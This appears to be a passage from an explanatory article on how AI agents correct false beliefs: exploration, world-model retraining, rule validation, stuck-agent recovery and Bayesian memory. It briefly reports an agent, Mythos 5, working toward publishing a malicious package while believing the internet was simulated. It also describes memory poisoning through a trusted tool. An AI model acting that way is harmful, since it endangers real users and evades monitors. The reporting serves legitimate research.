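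In *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its belief and acts as if that hypothesis were true. The pessimist would choose B 9% of the time at first, and 1.9% of the time after three failures in a row, because the agent explores less as it becomes more certain. The agent can draw only from the hypotheses it has, so Thompson sampling could not correct the agent whose two hypotheses were both false.

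An *information-seeking objective* adds a reward for learning. On Tuesday the delivery robot assigned a probability of 0.69 to the gate being locked, which is 0.89 bits of uncertainty. Looking at the lamp would reduce that uncertainty by 0.35 bits on average, to 0.54, while the long way would leave it unchanged. Even if the robot expects the courtyard route to take two minutes longer, it should go that way if it values a bit of information at more than about six minutes.

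Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large network, so developers use substitutes. A common one is to train several networks on the same data and reward the agent for going where their predictions disagree, since the networks usually agree where they have seen plenty of data. But they can also agree on a wrong prediction, as they did about the slippery zone in Cao and Bansal's driving test.

The timing of exploration matters. In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) simulated agents that learned a model of their environment while using it to act. Agents that chose actions only to reach their goals typically started with a poor model, because they had too little data or a bad starting point. This model led them to act in a poor and one-sided way, which produced more poor data, so the model stayed wrong. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley call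 this a *bad bootstrap*. These agents never stopped learning, so longer training is not a remedy if an agent keeps choosing the same kind of data.

### What exploration can cost

The pessimist loses half a payout on average when a trial of option B fails, but exploration in the real world can do permanent damage. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved in 2020 that, under an assumption about the real environment, an agent guaranteed to learn to act optimally in every computable environment is certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated. Such an agent can never stop testing whether some action it avoids is really the best one, and eventually it tests one that ends its ability to act.

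The agent with the dogmatic prior illustrates the dilemma. It was 95% sure that leaving its routine would send it to hell. With Thompson sampling, it would draw a more ordinary environment about once in 21 draws and leave the routine. Leaving would correct the belief at once if it was false, but would send the agent to hell if it was true.

Small risks also add up. If each of 20 untested commands has a 1% chance of destroying a database, an agent that tries them all has about an 18% chance of destroying it. Developers can reduce the risk by letting the agent experiment on a copy of the system, or by having one robot in a fleet try the gate and share the result with the others. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that explores by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more.

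Many deployed agents explore very little. Developers often turn off random actions when training ends, and a language model with fixed weights explores only if its instructions or habits lead it to, as may have happened with Agent 9 on the simulated island.

### Retraining a world model on the agent's own data

In 2012, Ross and Bagnell analysed a way to correct world models that fail in situations that a new policy leads the agent into. The developer fits a model, finds the best policy according to that model, and collects new data from the real environment. Half of the new data comes from running that policy and half from a fixed source that covers the environment more broadly. The developer then refits the model to all the data collected so far and repeats the process.

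In the example with four regions, the model's error of 21 about region 3 added only 0.0021 to the average error, because one recorded step in 10,000 came from there. Suppose the developer adds 10,000 steps, and the new policy collects half of them, all in region 3. That region then accounts for about a quarter of the data, and the same error adds about 5.25, so the next model can't fit the data without correcting it.

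Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested what happens when an agent cannot collect data this way. They trained agents on 31 simulated tasks with walking robots, robot arms and simple games. The agents used DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains its policy entirely on experience generated by its world model. An "Active" agent collected its own data over a million steps. A "Passive" agent had all of that data from the start but could not add to it. A "Tandem" agent received the same batches as the Active agent in the same order, and differed only in its network's random starting values.

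The Tandem agent and the other offline agent did worse than the Active agent on many tasks, whereas in ordinary supervised learning, two networks that train on the same images usually end up with similar accuracy. Each offline agent developed a slightly different policy, which led to states the Active agent had seldom visited. When the Active agent's model was too optimistic about some region, the agent went there and collected data that corrected the error. The offline agents could not collect such data, so their errors persisted.

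In a small maze, the typical place on the Active agent's final route appeared 650 times in the training data, compared with 54.5 times for the Passive agent and 37 for the Tandem agent. The Passive and Tandem agents, both trained offline, failed to reach the goal. They sometimes returned to familiar places, but their policies then led them away again.

A better world model does not always restore an agent's performance. When Chen and colleagues gave the Tandem agent an exact copy of the Active agent's model at every training step, its performance still suffered. The drop was minimal on a hopping task and large on a task with a four-legged robot. A Passive agent trained only on the second half of the Active agent's data, collected when that agent was already competent, made larger prediction errors and scored lower than one trained on all the data. Skilled behaviour covers few situations,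 and policy confounding arises under the same condition.

Letting the offline agents collect some of their own data repaired them. The Passive agent matched the Active agent when it collected 10% of its data itself. Chen and colleagues also tried collecting data only when it seemed necessary. Every 5,000 steps, they ran the agent for four episodes and compared its world model's error on them with its error on the stored data. If the error was more than 1.35 times as large, the agent collected another 2,000 steps of data. This gave similar results with an average of 5.67% self-generated data, ranging from 0.5% on a Space Invaders game to 9.8% on a robot arm task. However, the check itself requires running the agent in the real environment.

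The other repair was to train on data from an agent that was rewarded for exploring, using disagreement between networks as the reward. Passive agents trained on this data generally did better than the exploring agent itself, and on some tasks they matched the Active agent, which had trained for the task reward. On two difficult tasks they did much worse than agents trained on ordinary data, because much of the exploration was irrelevant to the task. On one of these tasks, an equal mix of task and exploration rewards worked better than either alone.

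All of this took place in simulation, in environments that did not change between training and testing. The adaptive check also has the same limitation as a monitor of prediction errors, because it never triggers data collection in regions that the agent avoids.

### Adding the missing hypothesis

More data does not help an agent whose hypotheses are all false. For example, the agent that attributed a constant bonus to its own actions needed a model with a constant term. An agent that does not know in advance what will change can treat the change as another unknown in its model.

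Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, do this by giving the agent a joint belief b(s, σ), where s is the state of the world and σ is the shift that has affected it. After action a and observation o', the new belief is

b'(s', σ) ∝ O(s', o') Σ_s T(s' | s, a; σ) b(s, σ)

This is the delivery robot's original update with one more unknown. T is the probability of moving from s to s' if the shift σ has occurred, and O is 1 if the observation fits the new state and 0 otherwise.

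Suppose the robot gives a 5% probability to the lock having been removed, and checks the gate every morning. With a lock, the gate would be open a third of the time in the long run, so finding it open on the first morning triples the odds that the lock is gone. An open gate with a lock stays open overnight with probability 0.8, so each further open morning multiplies the odds by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After ten open mornings, the robot believes the lock is probably gone. Even after a thousand open mornings, a robot without this hypothesis would still expect the open gate to lock itself overnight with probability 0.2.

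Ceriscioli and Mohan describe each shift with a table. For each value a variable would have had without the shift, the table gives the probabilities of the values it takes instead. For example, the table for removing the lock changes "locked" to "open" and leaves "open" unchanged. They prove that for any two distributions of a variable, some table of this kind turns the first into the second.

However, different shifts can produce the same data. Suppose a fair coin now lands heads 75% of the time. Half of the tails may be turning into heads, or all of the tails may be turning into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both shifts fit the flips equally well, but they predict different results for a coin that used to land heads every time. The first would leave that coin unchanged, while the second would make it land heads only half the time.

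Standard planning methods depend on the fact that, over a fixed number of steps, the best expected reward an agent can achieve is the highest of a finite set of linear functions of its belief. Their main theorem shows that this remains true for the joint belief, so the same methods apply. These methods may still be very slow, because if ten parts of the environment could each have changed in one way, the agent has 1,024 possible combinations to track for every state. The work is theoretical, and the agent still has to observe the gate directly.

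### Caution in unfamiliar situations

An agent might at least recognise that none of its hypotheses is reliable. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained agents to respond to *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty in which the probabilities are unknown.

In the main test, an agent chose one of two urns of ten marbles and received a random marble from it. The reward was 1 for a green marble, −1 for a red one and 0 for a white one. The researchers first trained 20 networks separately on these colours. The networks' estimates were similar for urns with familiar marbles but differed for urns with new colours. The researchers then trained another network to choose an urn using only the average and spread of these estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which had not been used to train the first 20 networks.

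Finally, Grau-Moya and colleagues introduced yellow marbles, which were new to every network. The agent avoided urns with many yellow marbles if blue marbles had reduced its reward, and sought them out if blue marbles had increased it. It had learned a general attitude to novelty from one example, so its caution is reliable only if other new things resemble that example. A similar test in a small grid world produced the same pattern, but these results don't show whether the method works in richer environments.

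Caution limits the harm a false belief can do, but it can also preserve the belief. An agent that avoids yellow marbles never finds out what they are worth. An agent that judges each option by its most pessimistic hypothesis has the same problem. Suppose it has three hypotheses, under which option B pays 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. It values B at 0.3 and takes option A, which it values more highly. Evidence about B would bring the three estimates together, but the agent has no reason to collect it. This caution may be right when a command could destroy a database, but it is a poor rule for low-stakes decisions such as choosing a route.

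### Rules that must pass a test

Developers often correct a language-model agent's false beliefs by changing the text and software around the model without changing its weights. Estimate-Verify-Update and the program that listed failed actions helped agents use evidence they had already received. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also makes the agent look for new evidence and controls which conclusions the agent may keep.

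The system stores what it learns as rules of the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y happens". It proposes a rule when a prediction fails, or when the agent doesn't know something that would affect its next decision. A new rule can prompt an experiment but doesn't affect the agent's plans. Before the experiment, the system specifies which results would support the rule and which would count against it.

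The system treats a rule as valid once enough evidence supports it from different episodes, objects and independent tests. The observation that suggested the rule isn't enough on its own. Successes the agent achieved by following the rule don't count as new support either, because they could make the rule appear to confirm itself. When a counterexample arrives, the system first narrows the rule to the cases it still fits. If too little support remains, the rule stops influencing the agent. The system retires the rule after repeated counterexamples if no support remains.

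The most relevant test used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In each run of 40 episodes, the agent had to open a locked door and pick up a box. A blue key opened the door in the first 20 episodes and a green key in the rest, but nobody told the agent about the switch. A red key, which matched the door's colour, never worked. In one version, the agent could pick up the box only with the door shut and its hands empty. In another, it had to operate the door twice, the second time with empty hands. A third version was closer to the model's predictions.

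Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with a version of it that had no learned rules and with WorldEvolver, which updates its knowledge after failed predictions. All three systems used Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Version of the task | No learned rules, before → after the switch | WorldEvolver, before → after | EvoBelief, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with door shut | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 61.7% → 95.0% |
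| Door needs two operations | 1.7% → 0% | 6.7% → 16.7% | 78.3% → 81.7% |
| Closer to expectations | 48.3% → 50.0% | 20.0% → 26.7% | 83.3% → 78.3% |

In two versions, EvoBelief succeeded more often after the switch because it had spent many early episodes on experiments, and what it learned remained true except for the rule about the key. When the blue key failed, the system retired that rule, experimented again and found the green key.

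The first two rows come from runs that Wang and colleagues had also used during development. On new runs, EvoBelief solved 69.6% of episodes, compared with 1.3% without learned rules. When they switched off the experiments, the important rules never gained enough support, and the success rate fell to what the model achieved with its original beliefs. The agent needed the experiments because it had to try things it did not expect to work, which it rarely did otherwise.

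After the key switch, the old belief was easy to correct because it failed as soon as the agent acted on it. A belief that something is impossible would be harder to correct. EvoBelief allows an experiment only if no valid rule already covers the question. If it had validated a rule that the gate is locked, and someone later removed the lock, the rule would probably prevent both the trip and the experiment that could refute it.

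The gains were smaller where the model already had most of the knowledge it needed. On ALFWorld's household tasks, EvoBelief raised the success rate with GPT-5.4 from 44.8% to 76.1%. When the agents could also look up their earlier actions and results, EvoBelief reached 76.9%, compared with 72.4% for WorldEvolver. In a simulated reactor laboratory, where the agent had to discover a numerical law, EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 normal tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the other methods completed none.

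All of these environments were text-based. Wang and colleagues note that real settings would require statistical tests, because chance can make a false rule look right. If a result follows an action half the time by chance, three tests will all support the wrong rule one time in eight. Wang and colleagues also suggest risk limits or human approval for experiments that could be costly or irreversible.

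### Recovering an agent that is stuck

The T³ training method ended an attempt when the agent seemed confused, but this doesn't help an agent that gets stuck after deployment. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Progression of States (*PoS*), which tries to help a stuck agent make progress again during the task.

PoS keeps a written description of the current situation, the goal, and what the agent still has to find out and do. After each action, the agent drafts an update. Another call to the same language model checks the draft for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for claims without evidence. The agent then revises the draft.

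PoS also calculates a health score over the last few steps:

H = 1 − max [P × max(S, R)]

P is the share of open questions, or of unfinished requirements, that have stayed open throughout. S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the same situation has come back. The outer maximum is the value for whichever is worse, the open questions or the unfinished requirements. If two of three questions have stayed open, four of five steps made no progress, and half the situations were repeats, H is at most 1 − 0.67 × 0.8 ≈ 0.47.

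When the score falls too low, the remedy depends on the pattern. If nothing is changing, PoS discourages the action that has no effect. If the agent is going in circles, PoS blocks one of the repeated moves. If the situation is changing but the agent isn't making progress on the current problem, PoS directs it back to that problem. PoS also requires new evidence if the agent lacks information, or a real change in the environment if the agent has work left to do.

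Luo and colleagues tested PoS on ALFWorld, on LOCA-Bench, which has tasks with very long descriptions, on diagnosing software failures (RCA-100) and on diagnosing patients (ClinDiag). These are the success rates with Qwen3.7-Plus:

| Method | ALFWorld | LOCA-Bench | RCA-100 | ClinDiag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history only | 62.7% | 43.6% | 24.3% | 38.9% |
| Best other method | 72.4% | 52.6% | 28.2% | 41.9% |
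| PoS | 88.8% | 56.4% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| PoS without consistency checks | 73.9% | 44.6% | 31.1% | 44.5% |
| PoS without recovery | 73.1% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 42.4% |

Writing down a belief helped much less without the checks and the recovery. On LOCA-Bench, PoS without either one did worse than the best other method. PoS also performed best with two stronger models, but they had less room to improve on easy tasks. GLM-5.3 already solved 93.3% of the ALFWorld tasks from the full history, and PoS raised this to 97.0%.

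On the software failures, PoS solved 40 of 103 cases, up from 25 for the agent with only its history, but it used about five times as many tokens, or 1.8 million per case. An agent that made five attempts and compared its answers would be a useful comparison, because it would use a similar number of tokens.

PoS detects a lack of progress, so it can miss a false belief when the agent is progressing well. Mythos 5 advanced step by step towards publishing its malicious package while it believed that the internet was simulated, and a health score of this kind might have stayed high throughout. The checker could also share the agent's mistake, since both use the same model.

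### Notes with degrees of confidence

A note such as "gate locked" doesn't record how sure the agent was or where it got the information. An agent could instead store a probability for each possible value and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Singh (2026) built such a memory in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* and found that the update often made no difference.

The first test used LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. On 385 questions, the Bayesian memory scored 36.8 on a strict measure of word overlap, and a version that kept only the latest value scored 36.3. The simpler version scored slightly higher on a more lenient measure. Most facts in these conversations come up once or change only once, so the latest statement is usually right.

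Singh then wrote 60 short scenarios with contradictory statements and had a language model estimate how reliable each statement was from its wording. "Confirmed" counted for more than "I think". Except in scenarios where the confident statements were false, the Bayesian memory now gave the right answer every time. Keeping the latest value was right in 67% of cases, and a language model that read all the statements was right in 90%. When the confident statements were false, the Bayesian memory was always wrong. Its success therefore depended on confidence being a sign of truth, which Singh had built into the other scenarios.

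Because an attacker can also write confidently, Singh capped a statement's reliability at the trustworthiness of its source. In a simulation, 50 false statements from an untrusted source did not overturn four statements from trusted sources. But the attack always succeeded when the false statements arrived through a trusted tool that did not pass on their origin.

The cap also blocks true corrections. If there are only two possible values, a statement with reliability r multiplies the odds that it is true by r/(1 − r). At a reliability of 0.3, the multiplier is 0.43, so the agent treats the statement as evidence that it is false. When Singh sent true corrections through a source with this rating, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. If the only person who knows about the lock writes from an untrusted address, each correction would make the robot more certain of its false belief that the gate is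 locked.

The memory also lets beliefs that receive no new evidence drift back towards uncertainty, which could help with outdated notes. If a belief keeps 99% of its strength each day, a 95% confidence that the gate is locked falls to about 66% after 100 days, which might be low enough to make the robot check. None of the conversation tests triggered this feature, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

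### Correcting the weights

Notes and rules correct a false belief only while the agent can read them. If someone deletes the file, or a new copy of the agent starts without it, the agent goes back to acting on the false belief in its weights. A lasting correction requires retraining on data from deployment, which can also remove self-delusion if the results in that data are real. But if the robot's deployment records contain only trips taken the long way, retraining on them will not teach it about the gate.

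Repeated retraining can also make a network worse at learning. Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn when trained on a long series of different tasks, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. In the worst cases, they learned new tasks no better than a shallow network. The problem also affected a simulated walking robot that had to adapt each time the friction of the floor changed. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it already knew. A network that has lost plasticity can train on new evidence but learns little from it.

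Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, regularly resets a small number of the network's least useful units to new random values, so that some units are always newly initialised. Lyle and colleagues argued in the same year that several separate mechanisms cause loss of plasticity, and that two common techniques, layer normalisation and weight decay, prevent much of it when used together.

These experiments used much smaller networks than today's language models and often changed the task hundreds or thousands of times. A developer who retrains an agent a few times a year may never notice the problem. It matters more for an agent that updates its weights continually during use, though updating this way is otherwise the most direct way to keep the agent's beliefs current.
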